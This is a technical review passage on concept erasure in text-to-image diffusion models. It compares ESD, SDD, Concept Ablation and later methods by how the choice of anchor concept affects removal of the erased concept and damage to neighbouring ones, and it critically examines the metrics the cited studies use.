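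Pushing the model strongly away from a concept doesn't guarantee complete removal. When the ESD paper erased ten object categories from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time, recognition of French horns fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, and parachutes from 98.0% to 23.8%. Recognition of churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model stopped drawing the crosses but still drew the buildings. Erasing French horns also did the most harm to the other nine categories, lowering accuracy on them from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing the English springer reduced its recognition from 92.5% to 6.2% and accuracy on the others from 76.6% to 62.6%.

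Like the UCE test, this one includes no other dog. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, ran a more demanding test of ESD-x on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each erased object, such as "dog", they listed related names that should disappear with it, such as "Chihuahua", and neighbours that should survive, such as "cat". Accuracy on the erased names fell from 83.33% to 3.33%, but on a held-out list of related names it fell only from 91.60% to 39.92%. On held-out neighbours it fell from 80.63% to 69.89%. When the erased concepts were celebrities, accuracy on other celebrities fell from 93.24% to 68.37%. ESD-x was a baseline for their own method, but small differences in tuning would not explain such a wide gap between the erased names and related ones.

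The formula also doesn't determine what the model should draw in place of the erased concept. The target only steers the model away from that concept, and many different pictures are consistent with that. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to map erased concepts to completely unrelated ones.

### Matching the empty prompt itself

Safe Self-Distillation, or SDD, drops the push. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train the model so that its response to the erased concept equals its response to no text at all:

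$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_{\theta'}(\varnothing)\big] \rVert^2$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its contents as constant, so training changes the model's response to the concept without directly changing its response to the empty prompt. Once the two responses match, the guidance scale no longer affects the output for the concept prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this an advantage over ESD, whose effect depends on guidance.

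The SDD paper tested nudity with 5,000 pictures from prompts such as "Japan body", covering 50 countries. NudeNet, at a cut-off of 0.7, flagged 74.18% of the unedited model's pictures and 1.68% after SDD. With ESD at $\eta = 3$, it flagged 14.32% for ESD-x and 43.30% for ESD-u, although the ESD paper recommends ESD-u for nudity. The prompts and the detector's cut-off differ between the two papers, so neither ranking looks safe to generalise. Most of ESD's improvement came within the first 500 training steps, and it still produced explicit pictures after 2,000 steps, when SDD's count was close to zero.

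SDD needs an extra precaution to get this result. It keeps a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of those of the copy being edited, with each step contributing 0.1%. The averaged copy generates the training images, and Kim and colleagues keep it as the final model. In their images for "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh" over 2,000 steps, the averaged copy continued to produce paintings of sunflowers without Van Gogh's style, but the copy being edited lost the concept of painting as well and drifted into photorealistic images. When training continued after the concept was gone, the copy being edited began to produce geometric patterns or plain single-colour backgrounds unrelated to the prompt.

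Kim and colleagues describe the patterns as overfitting, but the anchor may also contribute. SDD takes the empty-prompt response from the copy of the model being edited, and its loss has no term that keeps this response close to the original model's. Both prompts use the same cross-attention weights, so the anchor can drift while the concept moves towards it. The SDD paper does not test this explanation.

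The evidence on image quality conflicts. Kim and colleagues found that after erasing nudity, SDD's CLIP score on everyday captions was 0.2673, close to ESD-x's 0.2690 and a little below the unedited model's 0.2771. In Fuchi and Takagi's later comparison, SDD was the only method whose score on general captions collapsed. But Fuchi and Takagi erased objects, while Kim and colleagues reported these scores only for nudity and other harmful content, so SDD may do less damage when erasing some kinds of concept than others.

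### What the empty prompt contains

During Stable Diffusion's training, its developers replaced some captions at random with an empty string, so that guidance would have a prediction made without a prompt to compare with. Because these blank captions were paired with all kinds of images, the model's prediction for the empty prompt is an average over its training images, and an image generated from that prompt is a sample of whatever was common among them. The subject changes with the random starting noise. The generated images also carry the biases of images scraped from the web, including harmful content.

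In this sense, an empty prompt is the broadest category, "picture", which still includes springers. To compare the kinds of target with made-up numbers, suppose that 1% of the pictures the model draws without a prompt show springers, 9% show other dogs and 90% show anything else. Suppose also that the caption "English springer" fits a springer picture with probability 0.9, a picture of another dog with probability 0.005 and any other picture with probability 0.0001. ESD's formula divides each share by the corresponding caption probability, then rescales the results to add up to one.

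| Target for the prompt "English springer" | Springers | Other dogs | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Empty prompt | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| ESD with $\eta = 1$ | about 0.0001% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Superclass "dog" | 10% | 90% | 0% |

ESD removes nearly all the springers, but it also makes other dogs about 45 times rarer than they are under the empty prompt, because other dogs resemble springers more than teapots do. A user who asks for a dog will almost never get one. The empty prompt also rarely gives a dog, and it leaves a few springers. The superclass nearly always gives a dog, but one time in ten that dog is a springer. The table does not account for guidance or for collateral damage, which depends on the shared weights.

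ESD and SDD train only on the erased name, but real prompts contain other words too, so the result for "an English springer on a beach" depends on how the edit generalises. If the edited model treated the whole prompt as empty, the beach would vanish with the dog. In practice, the surrounding words often keep some influence. After the nudity edit, for example, "Japan body" still gave Japanese backgrounds and clothing. But surrounding words can also lose their influence, as the drift into photographs in the sunflower example shows.

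The main argument for the empty prompt is convenience. It works for any concept, and the user doesn't have to choose a replacement, which is awkward for concepts like "violence" or "nudity". Kim and colleagues made this argument against methods that require a named replacement.

### Redirecting to a broader category

Kumari and colleagues let the user choose the anchor, as long as it is broader than the erased concept or similar to it. Their method, Concept Ablation, replaced Grumpy Cat with "cat", Snoopy with "dog", Nemo with "fish" and R2D2 with "robot". For Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, the anchor was a generic painting.

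To erase Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 captions containing the word "cat" and generated 1,000 images from them. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each caption, giving pairs such as "a cute little cat" and "a cute little Grumpy Cat". For artists, they collected captions of paintings and added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh". The model learns to ignore one part of a caption and follow the rest, so a request for olive trees in Van Gogh's style should produce an ordinary painting of olive trees. ESD and SDD don't train on captions like these.

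Both of the method's training variants use these pairs. Let $x_t$ be a noisy version of one of the cat images, $c_e$ the caption with "Grumpy Cat" and $c_a$ the caption with "cat". The model-based variant, which matches noise predictions, minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, c_a)\big] - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, c_e)\rVert$$

and the noise-based variant, which trains on mismatched captions, minimises

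$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, c_e)\rVert$$

where $\epsilon$ is the random noise that the program added to the image. The model-based variant, the faster of the two, did better on Nemo and R2D2, probably because the model's own prediction is a steadier training signal than fresh random noise.

The model-based loss follows from the more general aim of making the distribution of pictures for "Grumpy Cat" match the distribution for "cat", with the mismatch measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution with fixed variance, and the divergence between two such distributions depends only on the squared difference of their means. Since each mean is a simple function of the predicted noise, the divergence reduces to a sum of squared differences between noise predictions, averaged over pictures of the anchor.

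Strictly, the anchor prediction should come from a frozen copy of the original model. To save time and memory, Kumari and colleagues instead used the current prediction of the model being edited, much as SDD does. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", training on one name can disturb the other, so for Grumpy Cat they added a term that trains the model on ordinary cat pictures with ordinary cat captions. This term, which SDD lacks, holds the anchor roughly in place.

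Each edit took about five minutes. On CLIP-based measures, the erased characters and styles disappeared and related concepts mostly survived. FID on everyday captions rose from 16.35 for the original model to an average of 16.99. The edit was less reliable when it changed only the text embedding and not cross-attention, because a small spelling mistake in the prompt then brought the character back. Removing Van Gogh's style also slightly degraded Monet's, and *All but One* raises the same problem of effects on nearby concepts.

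Kumari and colleagues also applied this approach to a combination of concepts, "kids with guns", using "kids" as the anchor and adding training on kids and guns separately. Afterward, images generated from the combined prompt matched "kids" about as well as before (the CLIP score went from 0.63 to 0.62) but matched "guns" less well (0.60 to 0.52).

Most of the paper takes the anchor as given, but one experiment on erasing Grumpy Cat replaces the anchor "cat" with "British Shorthair cat", a breed, and with "Felidae", the scientific name of the cat family. Both anchors worked, and the paper concludes that the method is robust to the choice. One erased concept is thin evidence for that conclusion. Grumpy Cat was a single famous animal with a distinctive face, and all three anchors lead to ordinary cats. The experiment didn't use an anchor outside the cat family or erase a concept as broad as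 a breed, so it can't show what happens with more distant anchors. Later head-to-head comparisons covered a much wider range.

### When a superclass still contains the erased concept

A superclass anchor becomes unreliable when the erased concept makes up a large share of the category. If corgis are common in the training images, the prompt "dog" will often produce one, so even a model that has perfectly learned to treat "corgi" as "dog" would still draw some corgis when asked for one. Grumpy Cat is a mild case because few cat pictures show that cat. Styles may be harder. If the pictures that the model associates with "painting" tend to resemble Van Gogh's, a redirected Van Gogh prompt will tend to produce that style too.

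Kumari and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed memorised images, which are near-copies of training pictures that certain prompts produce. They asked ChatGPT for five prompts describing similar content to use as anchors, but in many cases these also produced the memorised image. An edit with those anchors would have redirected the prompt to the picture it was meant to remove. So they generated more paraphrases, added the three that reproduced the picture most to the list of prompts to erase, and kept the ten that reproduced it least as anchors. They then used an automatic similarity check to discard the remaining copies from the training images. With these precautions, the edit reduced the average share of near-copies across eight cases from 60.1% to 0.3%. The same approach would work for erasing "corgi" with the anchor "dog", by removing corgis from the dog pictures, but it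 needs a detector for the erased concept as well as an anchor word.

A broader word also isn't necessarily close to the erased concept inside the model. Xue and colleagues measured distances between CLIP text embeddings and found "dog" closer to "cat" (0.419) than to "guide dog" (0.539). *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* also shows this for Stable Diffusion 1.4, after multiplication by the key and value matrices. The table gives the average cosine similarity between a concept and its anchor, where 1 means the same direction.

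| Erased concepts | Related generic anchor | Random anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 celebrities | 0.482 | 0.367 |
| 50 artistic styles | 0.651 | 0.344 |
| 80 everyday objects (COCO) | 0.606 | 0.511 |
| 600 object classes (OpenImages) | 0.574 | 0.489 |

For artists, a generic anchor is much closer to the erased concept than a random one. For ordinary objects, the advantage is small and varies a lot from case to case. Among the celebrities, similarity to the generic anchor ranged from 0.126 to 0.881. With the simple closed-form edit, the distance between the anchor and the erased concept determines how much the edit damages neighbouring concepts, so redirecting two different celebrities to "person" could have quite different effects on everyone else.

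Many concepts have no obvious superclass. Lu and colleagues found none that suited the ten everyday objects they erased with MACE, and no noun is a good answer to Kim and colleagues' question about "violence". Other concepts have too many possible superclasses. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* gives the example of Barack Obama, whom a user could redirect to "person", "African American" or "U.S. president". Each gives different pictures, and Obama makes up a larger share of the two narrower categories. A language model can propose candidates, but someone still has to decide how general the replacement should be. The paper calls the choice inherently subjective.

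Xue and colleagues think that redirecting to a superclass leaves too much of the concept behind, or that its proponents haven't analysed the trade-offs. The criticism about trade-offs is fair to the 2023 paper. The corgi problem is consistent with the criticism that too much of the concept remains, but Xue and colleagues' main results don't include Concept Ablation, so they don't measure how large the problem is.

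### Fixed anchors in 2026

Researchers still usually pick anchors by hand. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* calls mapping a concept to a user-supplied generic anchor the "standard setup" and takes most of its anchors from earlier papers.

| Erased concepts | Anchor |
|---|---|
| Celebrities (Barack Obama, Rihanna, Margot Robbie, David Beckham) | person |
| Styles (Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet, Jackson Pollock) | a painting in the style of an artist |
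| Nudity | dressed person |
| Mickey Mouse | cartoon |
| MacBook | laptop |
| R2D2 | robot |
| Grumpy Cat | cat |

The last two rows use the same pairs as Kumari and colleagues (2023). "Dressed person" differs from the other anchors on the list because it is the opposite of the erased concept, not a category that contains it. Nudity has no usable superclass because the obvious one, "person", includes naked people.

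The method uses these anchors more loosely than Concept Ablation does. Let $p_e$ and $p_a$ be the embeddings of the erased concept and its anchor, $W$ the original key or value matrix and $W'$ the edited one. One part of the loss, the push, lowers the similarity between $W'p_e$ and $Wp_e$ until it falls below a set margin. Another part, the pull, is

$$\max\!\left(m - \frac{\cos(W'p_e,\,Wp_a)}{\cos(Wp_e,\,Wp_a)},\; 0\right)$$

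The fraction measures how much of its original similarity to the anchor the concept has kept. The method sets $m$ to 0.40, a value chosen through a search on separate celebrities, so the pull stops once the concept keeps at least 40% of that similarity. If "nurse" starts with a similarity of 0.9 to "professional" and "street performer" with 0.4, the edited versions must keep at least 0.36 and 0.16. The erased concept only has to move away from its original representation while staying somewhat similar to the broader category, which should require a smaller change to the weights than redirecting it fully to the anchor.

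Two more terms protect the anchors. One keeps the matrix's output for the generic word close to its original direction and has a weight of 32, compared with 1 for the push and the pull. The other keeps the response to the empty prompt unchanged at the noisiest denoising step. Both address weaknesses of the 2023 methods, whose loss did not prevent an empty-prompt anchor from drifting and whose training could disturb the superclass.

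Negative guidance is still common too. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) includes ESD among its baselines, and Xue and colleagues built their loss on ESD's target, which they call the "anchor" prediction. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* includes a small comparison on FLUX, a newer image generator, covering Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse. It measures preservation by the distance between the edited and the original model's pictures, where lower is better. ESD removed the concepts completely, with a detection rate of 0.00, but its distance was 1,511.69. The closed-form method UCE had a distance of 268.42 and a detection rate of 0.33, and it failed to erase Mickey Mouse. The push-pull method had a distance of 239.61 and a detection rate of 0.01. Erasing Mickey Mouse with ESD also changed Donald Duck substantially. The paper presents this study as preliminary, and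 it covers only three concepts, but the result agrees with ESD's effect on neighbouring concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The paper's experiments vary the margins, the distance measure, the preservation terms and the choice of word fragments, but keep the anchors fixed. Random anchors appear only in the similarity measurements above, not in any edit. The experiments therefore don't test whether "cartoon" was a better anchor for Mickey Mouse than "mouse". Three years earlier, Kumari and colleagues had tried two alternative anchors for one cat.

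## Which kind of anchor does best when nothing else is changed?

Kumari and colleagues tested three anchors for one famous cat, which left open whether the choice matters for other concepts or for more distant anchors. Three later studies, all mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, kept the erasure method and its settings fixed and changed only the anchor. All three found less damage to retained concepts when the anchor was close to the erased concept. Their results differ for unrelated anchors. One of the studies also measures erasure on a scale that is easy to misread.

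### Where the damage falls

Before comparing anchors, Bui and colleagues measured the damage from the most common one, the empty prompt. Their test set, NetFive, has 25 ImageNet classes in five groups, each with one concept to erase and four related classes. The table shows how many of 500 pictures of the erased concept had the related class among an image classifier's top ten guesses.

| Group | Erased concept | Related classes |
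|---|---|---|
| Dogs | English springer | Clumber spaniel (315), English setter (160), Blenheim spaniel (45), Border collie (39) |
| Vehicles | Garbage truck | Moving van (244), fire engine (188), ambulance (97), school bus (33) |
| Instruments | French horn | Bassoon (327), trombone (210), oboe (199), saxophone (38) |
| Buildings | Church | Monastery (445), bell cote (274), dome (134), library (17) |
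| Equipment | Cassette player | Polaroid camera (78), loudspeaker (51), typewriter keyboard (19), projector (9) |

The concepts in some groups are more alike than those in others. The classifier output "monastery" for 445 of the 500 churches, but for cassette players it output "Polaroid camera", the most closely related concept, only 78 times.

Erasing each concept in turn produces a matrix with one row per erased concept and one column per class. Each cell is the fall in that class's detection rate, which is the share of the class's pictures that the classifier recognises within its top five guesses.

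Redirecting "English springer" to the empty prompt reduced detection of springers to zero. Detection of the other four dogs also fell sharply, while most of the remaining classes hardly changed. The other rows look similar, a pattern the paper calls locality. Erasing "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" or "nudity", none of which is closely related to any of the 25 classes, also had little effect on them.

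The matrix is not symmetric, since erasing one concept can damage a second more than erasing the second damages the first. The simple closed-form edit has the same property. Swapping the erased concept and its neighbour in the formula leaves their overlap unchanged, but the anchor may be further from one concept than from the other, and the two embeddings may differ in length. Bui and colleagues fine-tune the model to match noise predictions, so the formula is only a guide to their results.

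Two classes broke the pattern. Every edit damaged "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells), even when the erased concept was unrelated. The unedited model already drew both badly, with detection rates of roughly 60% to 80%, and one of its failed oboe pictures shows a man and no oboe. Weakly learned concepts may be fragile inside the model, but counting each picture as simply correct or incorrect also exaggerates their losses. Suppose the classifier's scores for a class follow a bell curve and a picture counts as correct when its score passes a cut-off. If 60% of pictures pass, the average score is only 0.25 standard deviations above the cut-off. If 99% pass, it is 2.33 above. An edit that lowers every score by half a standard deviation then takes the weak class from 60% to 40%, and the strong class from 99% to about 97%.

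For the same reason, a top-five count can miss mild damage to classes that the model draws well. When Bui and colleagues counted only the classifier's first guess, the pattern was similar but less pronounced, and the detection rate for oboes fell by more than 30 points after every edit. Measures based on the classifier's confidence also showed weak effects on unrelated classes. The paper's claim therefore covers only strong damage, which is limited to closely related classes.

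Other experiments support that claim. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 the matrix had the same structure, except that the two fragile classes were "bell cote" and "projector". Zhang and colleagues measured damage with a different method on different concepts, and found that close neighbours of the erased concept lost six to ten times as much as random unrelated concepts. Their result is useful support because Bui's group used an image classifier both to pick the related concepts and to measure the harm to them. Locality applies to styles too. *AdvAnchor* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several erasure methods on nine artists. Removing Cezanne's style greatly affected pictures in the styles of Van Gogh, Jackson Pollock and Caravaggio, while removing Keith Haring's had little effect on the others.

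### From a synonym to the empty prompt

Bui and colleagues erased one concept from each group seven times, using a different anchor each time: a synonym, two related concepts, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. Whichever anchor they used, the damage stayed local and affected "bell cote" and "oboe".

Synonyms did the least damage and were the least effective at erasing. One of the paper's examples is redirecting "garbage truck" to "waste collection vehicle". The classifier's top five guesses included "garbage truck" for every picture the unedited model drew from that phrase, so an edit that reproduced this anchor perfectly would still draw garbage trucks.

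Among the anchors that erased the concept, close relatives preserved the other classes best in all five groups. "Clumber spaniel" worked well for the English springer, and both "moving van" and "school bus" worked for the garbage truck. The moving van is a much closer relative than the school bus, since the classifier confused garbage trucks with moving vans 244 times and with school buses only 33 times. Within a group, the anchor may therefore not have to be the nearest relative.

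Broader categories did worse as anchors than Bui and colleagues had expected. Performance on related concepts still dropped when the English springer was redirected to "dog" and the French horn to "musical instrument horn". Erasure was also weaker. The paper reports 83% for "garbage truck" redirected to "truck", 91% for "French horn" to "musical instrument horn" and 78% for "cassette player" to "audio device", and describes these as small losses of erasing performance.

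The description fits only if the percentages are drops in the detection rate, because as rates after the edit they would mean the edits had barely worked. The classifier detected a garbage truck in 99.2% of the unedited model's pictures, a French horn in 100% and a cassette player in 96.6%, so these drops leave about 16%, 9% and 19%. The broader category still contains the erased concept, just as dogs include corgis.

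The two unrelated anchors and the empty prompt did about the same amount of damage, and more than the close relatives did.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of choosing a close relative as the anchor. "Clumber spaniel", "moving van" and "school bus" are among the 25 classes used to measure damage. The training objective also has a term that preserves one concept, which is the anchor in the authors' account of earlier methods. If the comparison followed the same rule, redirecting the springer to "Clumber spaniel" also trained the model to keep drawing Clumber spaniels, while redirecting it to the empty prompt protected no dog. Part of the benefit would then come from protecting a close relative rather than from redirecting the erased concept to it. This probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because each group has other relatives that the term does not cover.

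### Close to the concept, without its defining features

Zhao and colleagues varied the wording of the anchor as well as its meaning. For each erased concept, they used ChatGPT to generate single words of four kinds: the closest type, the type that the concept imitates, its parent class and the least similar type. They measured how close each anchor was to the erased concept by comparing pictures of the two using FID.

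The next tests used the words in sentences. In one version, both prompts used the same short template, such as "A picture of a Van Gogh's painting", with the anchor replacing Van Gogh in the second prompt. In another, both prompts began with the same long sentence. The last group of anchors replaced the word with a description written by ChatGPT. Some descriptions covered all the anchor's visible features, including those it shares with the erased concept, while others left out the features that define the erased concept. For an English springer, the second kind might mention a medium-sized gun dog with long ears but omit the breed's typical markings.

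They generated 1,000 pictures for each erased concept to test removal. To test preservation, they used 1,859 pictures from prompts covering ImageNet's 1,000 categories for objects, and 2,000 pictures in the styles of the eight remaining artists for styles. They identified objects with a standard classifier and styles with one they trained on pictures from the unedited model.

The object test has fewer than two pictures per category, too few to show much about how an edit affects neighbouring concepts. If an edit ruined all the other spaniel breeds, the average would hardly change. The style test has 250 pictures per artist, so it can detect such damage.

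Three results came out of the comparison, and the paper words each one cautiously.

- Words closer to the erased concept often preserved other concepts better.
- Longer shared sentences generally preserved other concepts better.
- The description without the defining features usually did better than the other versions on both removal and preservation.

The shared sentence has this effect because CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so the words of an identical opening get identical embeddings in both prompts. Only the words from the first difference onwards can make the two noise predictions differ. The longer the shared opening, the more alike the predictions are, and the less the edit has to change.

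Closeness alone is not enough, though, since an anchor identical to the erased concept changes nothing. The findings about word similarity and sentence length concern only preservation, but with descriptions, removal improved too. This suggests that an anchor can be close to the erased concept in most respects as long as it lacks the few features that make the concept recognisable. Zhao and colleagues then used this principle to construct anchors by numerical search.

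Descriptions differ from single words in length, grammar and content, so comparing them can't show which difference helped. The comparison between the two kinds of description is cleaner, although it relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which features define a concept.

Repeated fine-tuning runs under identical settings gave noticeably different models, so the results for each erased concept are averages of three runs. If each anchor is tried in only one run, a small gap between two anchors may be due to this variation rather than the anchors.

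### What each type removes and what it damages

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest numbers. They erased ten concepts: cat, corgi, Pikachu, Hello Kitty, Mickey Mouse, the Eiffel Tower, garbage truck, ambulance, knife and teddy bear. They sorted the anchors into five types and held everything else constant. The paper uses SPEED, the closed-form method that allows only changes with no effect on a protected set, in a related experiment on anchors, so they probably used it here too.

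For the corgi, the anchors were as follows.

| Type | Anchors for "corgi" |
|---|---|
| Overlapping | Welsh corgi, Pembroke corgi |
| Visually similar | Dachshund, shiba inu |
| Generic or empty | Dog, the empty prompt |
| Sibling | Poodle, beagle, basset hound, chihuahua, French bulldog, pug |
| Unrelated | Banana, airplane |

They measured how strongly the model responded to each concept before and after the edit. Suppression is the share of the response to the erased concept that the edit removed. With $R$ for the response,

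$$S = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{edited}}}{R_{\text{original}}}$$

Damage is the same share, calculated for retained concepts instead. The paper reports it for close neighbours (boundary damage), for random unrelated concepts, and for a broad pool of other concepts (global damage). The last column below is boundary damage divided by suppression.

| Anchor type | Suppression | Boundary damage | Global damage | Boundary damage per unit of suppression |
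|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 0.0423 | 0.0138 | 0.0085 | 0.33 |
| Visually similar | 0.1008 | 0.0198 | 0.0125 | 0.20 |
| Generic or empty | 0.1292 | 0.0256 | 0.0147 | 0.20 |
| Sibling | 0.1552 | 0.0229 | 0.0127 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.2529 | 0.0454 | 0.0252 | 0.18 |

Siblings suppressed the erased concept more than generic or empty anchors did, with slightly less damage. Compared with unrelated anchors, they suppressed it about 39% less and did half the damage. The last column helps weigh this trade-off by giving the damage per unit of suppression. In the simple closed-form edit, raising the penalty $k$ reduces the erased concept's movement and the neighbours' movement by the same proportion. A weaker edit towards an unrelated anchor could therefore match a sibling's suppression, and at 0.18 per unit it would cause boundary damage of about 0.028, compared with the sibling's 0.023.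 By this rough calculation, siblings keep a modest advantage over unrelated anchors. Generic and empty anchors don't, because a weakened edit towards an unrelated anchor would match their suppression with slightly less damage.

The global and boundary columns are not comparable. For the global pool, the paper counts losses and ignores gains, so random variation alone would produce some global damage. In the boundary pool, a concept that improves can offset one that gets worse.

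### Small numbers on a short scale

Whether a suppression of 0.155 suggests a failed erasure depends on what the response measures. The model seems to have kept 84% of its response to the corgi, but for objects the response is probably the CLIP score. In the paper's larger anchor experiment, the average fall in response and the average share remaining for 100 objects imply a starting value of about 0.29, which is typical for the CLIP similarity between a picture and a matching text.

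CLIP scores stay well above zero even when a concept disappears. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues redirected "cat" to "dog". Recognition of cats fell from 100% to 0%, but the CLIP score fell only 24%, from 27.73 to 21.01. When they redirected "dog" to "cat", recognition fell to 3% and the score fell by 16%. Compared with these drops, unrelated anchors, at 0.253, came close to removing the concept completely, and siblings may have come closer than their raw number suggests. Damage to neighbouring concepts also looks more serious. If losing a neighbour entirely lowers its score by about 0.24, then boundary damage of 0.045 is almost a fifth of a total loss.

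CLIP scores also put close anchors at a disadvantage. A picture of a poodle is more similar to the text "corgi" than a picture of a banana is, so the sibling anchor would get a lower suppression score even if both redirections worked perfectly. The gap between 0.155 and 0.253 therefore reflects both how much of the corgi remains and how much the replacement resembles a corgi. A classifier's count of corgis would separate the two better. The damage columns do not have this problem because they cover retained concepts, which the edit should leave alone.

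The averages come without any measure of spread, and some of the differences are tiny. Boundary damage differs by 0.0027 between sibling anchors and generic or empty anchors, which could easily be chance with only ten concepts.

### A score with a ceiling

To combine removal and damage, Zhang and colleagues define a summary score, which they call the Boundary Controlled Trade-off Score:

$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{\tau},\,1\right)(1-D)$$

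Here $S$ is suppression, $D$ is the combined damage to other concepts, and $\tau$ is the suppression threshold for the erased concept. More suppression raises the score until it reaches the threshold, after which the first factor stays at 1 and only damage changes the score. This makes sense because once the model no longer generates corgis, stronger erasure only damages other dogs. Sibling anchors had the highest average score across the ten concepts.

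How much this ranking means depends on the threshold. For a later experiment in the paper, the threshold is 80% of the best suppression that any of the compared anchors achieved, with a minimum of 0.05. Applying that rule to the averages in the table gives $\tau = 0.8 \times 0.2529 = 0.202$. Taking boundary plus random damage as $D$, as the later experiment does, siblings score

$$\frac{0.1552}{0.202}\,(1-0.0257) \approx 0.75$$

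and unrelated anchors score $1-0.0498 \approx 0.95$. Unrelated anchors would win easily. Siblings come out ahead only if the threshold is low enough for them to pass it. At a threshold of 0.155 or less, they score 0.97 and unrelated anchors 0.95.

The published ranking must therefore come from a lower threshold, a rescaling of damage that makes it count for more, or differences between concepts that don't show in the averages. Any of these could be justified. A developer who erases an artist's style to satisfy a legal claim might set the threshold high and prefer an unrelated anchor. Someone who removes one breed from a pet-portrait service would care more about damage to the other breeds. The score's formula fixes one balance between suppression and damage, so the separate columns for each are more useful than the score.

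Each concept had six sibling anchors and two of each other type. Zhang and colleagues say they wanted to cover more of the region and avoid depending on one hand-picked sibling. The extra anchors don't bias the sibling average upwards, but that average comes from 60 edits and each of the others from 20, so one unusual anchor could shift the other averages much more.

### What counts as a close relative

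The studies use words such as "sibling" and "related" for different sets of concepts. Bui and colleagues judged closeness by which classes the classifier confused, which put the Clumber spaniel very close to the English springer. Zhang and colleagues separate siblings from concepts that look like the erased one. For the cat, they count tiger and lynx as "visually similar" and raccoon, elephant, giraffe, bear, wolf and rabbit as siblings, some of which are not much like a cat.

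The Clumber spaniel would probably belong with the visually similar anchors in this scheme, which did less boundary damage than siblings (0.0198 compared with 0.0229) but also suppressed less (0.1008 compared with 0.1552). On that match, the two studies agree on part of the order for preservation: synonyms do the least damage, related concepts do more, and generic anchors do more still. They differ on how far the anchor should be from the erased concept. Bui and colleagues found that anchors as close as the Clumber spaniel were far enough away to erase the concept, but in the five-type experiment the anchor had to be somewhat further away for suppression to rise above the level of generic anchors.

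Even within one paper, the same anchor can be classified as different types. Zhang and colleagues list the dachshund as visually similar to the corgi in their five-type experiment, but use it as the corgi's sibling anchor in their main experiments.

Superclass anchors are hard to place in the same order because the table reports only an average for the "generic or empty" type. For each of the ten concepts, that type included one generic word, such as "dog" or "landmark", and the empty prompt. The results for "truck" and "audio device" in the seven-anchor test are therefore more direct evidence on superclasses.

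### Is an unrelated word worse than no text?

In the seven-anchor test, unrelated words and the empty prompt did about the same damage, but in the five-type experiment, unrelated words did clearly more boundary damage than the generic and empty anchors (0.045 compared with 0.026).

Some of this conflict comes from averaging the empty prompt with a superclass. If the superclasses did less damage, the empty prompt alone did more than the average of 0.026. If the superclasses did only as much damage as the overlapping anchors, 0.0138, the empty prompt would have done 0.0374, which is much closer to the figure for unrelated words but still below it. The empty prompt would match unrelated words only if the superclasses did almost no damage, about 0.006.

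A third set of results supports the opposite conclusion. Sun and colleagues, whose method rotates the key and value matrices, tried different anchors while erasing five CIFAR-10 classes one at a time. The table gives the classifier's average accuracy.

| Anchor | Erased class still recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 7.38% | 97.91% |
| Random concept | 6.20% | 98.28% |
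| Anchor chosen by the authors | 4.61% | 98.68% |

Random anchors did slightly better than the empty prompt on both measures, but the empty prompt erased "bird" more fully, with recognition after the edit at 3.12% compared with 5.62% for a random anchor. All the differences in preservation were under one percentage point, and CIFAR-10 has few closely related classes that an edit could damage.

Celebrities are a harder test because the retained concepts are related to the erased ones. Sun and colleagues erased 100 celebrities together, once with the empty prompt as the anchor and once with the unrelated word "car". Recognition of the erased celebrities was almost the same, at 4.28% with the empty prompt and 4.48% with "car". Recognition of the retained celebrities was higher with "car", at 94.68% compared with 91.58%.

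The results may vary because the erasure method and the particular words can each change how the kinds of anchor rank. With the simple closed-form edit, the damage depends on how far the anchor is from the erased concept inside the model, and an unrelated word can be nearer or further than the empty prompt. Zhang and colleagues drew their 20 unrelated anchors from only seven words, and used "knife" for six of them.

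## Can a suitable anchor be picked before the model is edited?

The comparisons so far required a separate edit and a new batch of test images for each anchor. A developer with a list of concepts to erase would rather choose each anchor first and edit once.

SELECT uses only language models to pick a suitable anchor before the image model is edited, which takes about four seconds per concept. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Beyond Fixed Anchors*, which they later revised with a different list of test objects.

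### From a list of siblings to one anchor

To erase the corgi, SELECT uses a language model, DeepSeek, to generate sibling concepts. The instructions require each candidate to share the corgi's parent category and be about equally specific, which excludes "dog" as too broad and "banana" as too distant. They also exclude synonyms, subtypes and anything that keeps the corgi's identity while changing a minor detail. SELECT then deletes duplicates, names that contain the erased concept, and candidates that conflict with another concept due for erasure.

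The next step tries to prevent re-emergence. Words that people associate with a concept can bring it back even if the prompt doesn't name it, and Zhang and colleagues expect this to happen more often when the anchor has the same associations. They measure associations with BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks. The program starts with a set of words linked to the erased concept and inserts each candidate into five sentence templates, such as "When thinking about {x}, people also think about ___". Let $W(x,w)$ be the probability, averaged over the templates, that BERT fills the blank with the word $w$ when the sentence is about $x$. The activation ratio of a candidate anchor $a$ for the erased concept $c_e$ is

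$$U(a) = \frac{W(a,w)}{W(c_e,w)}$$

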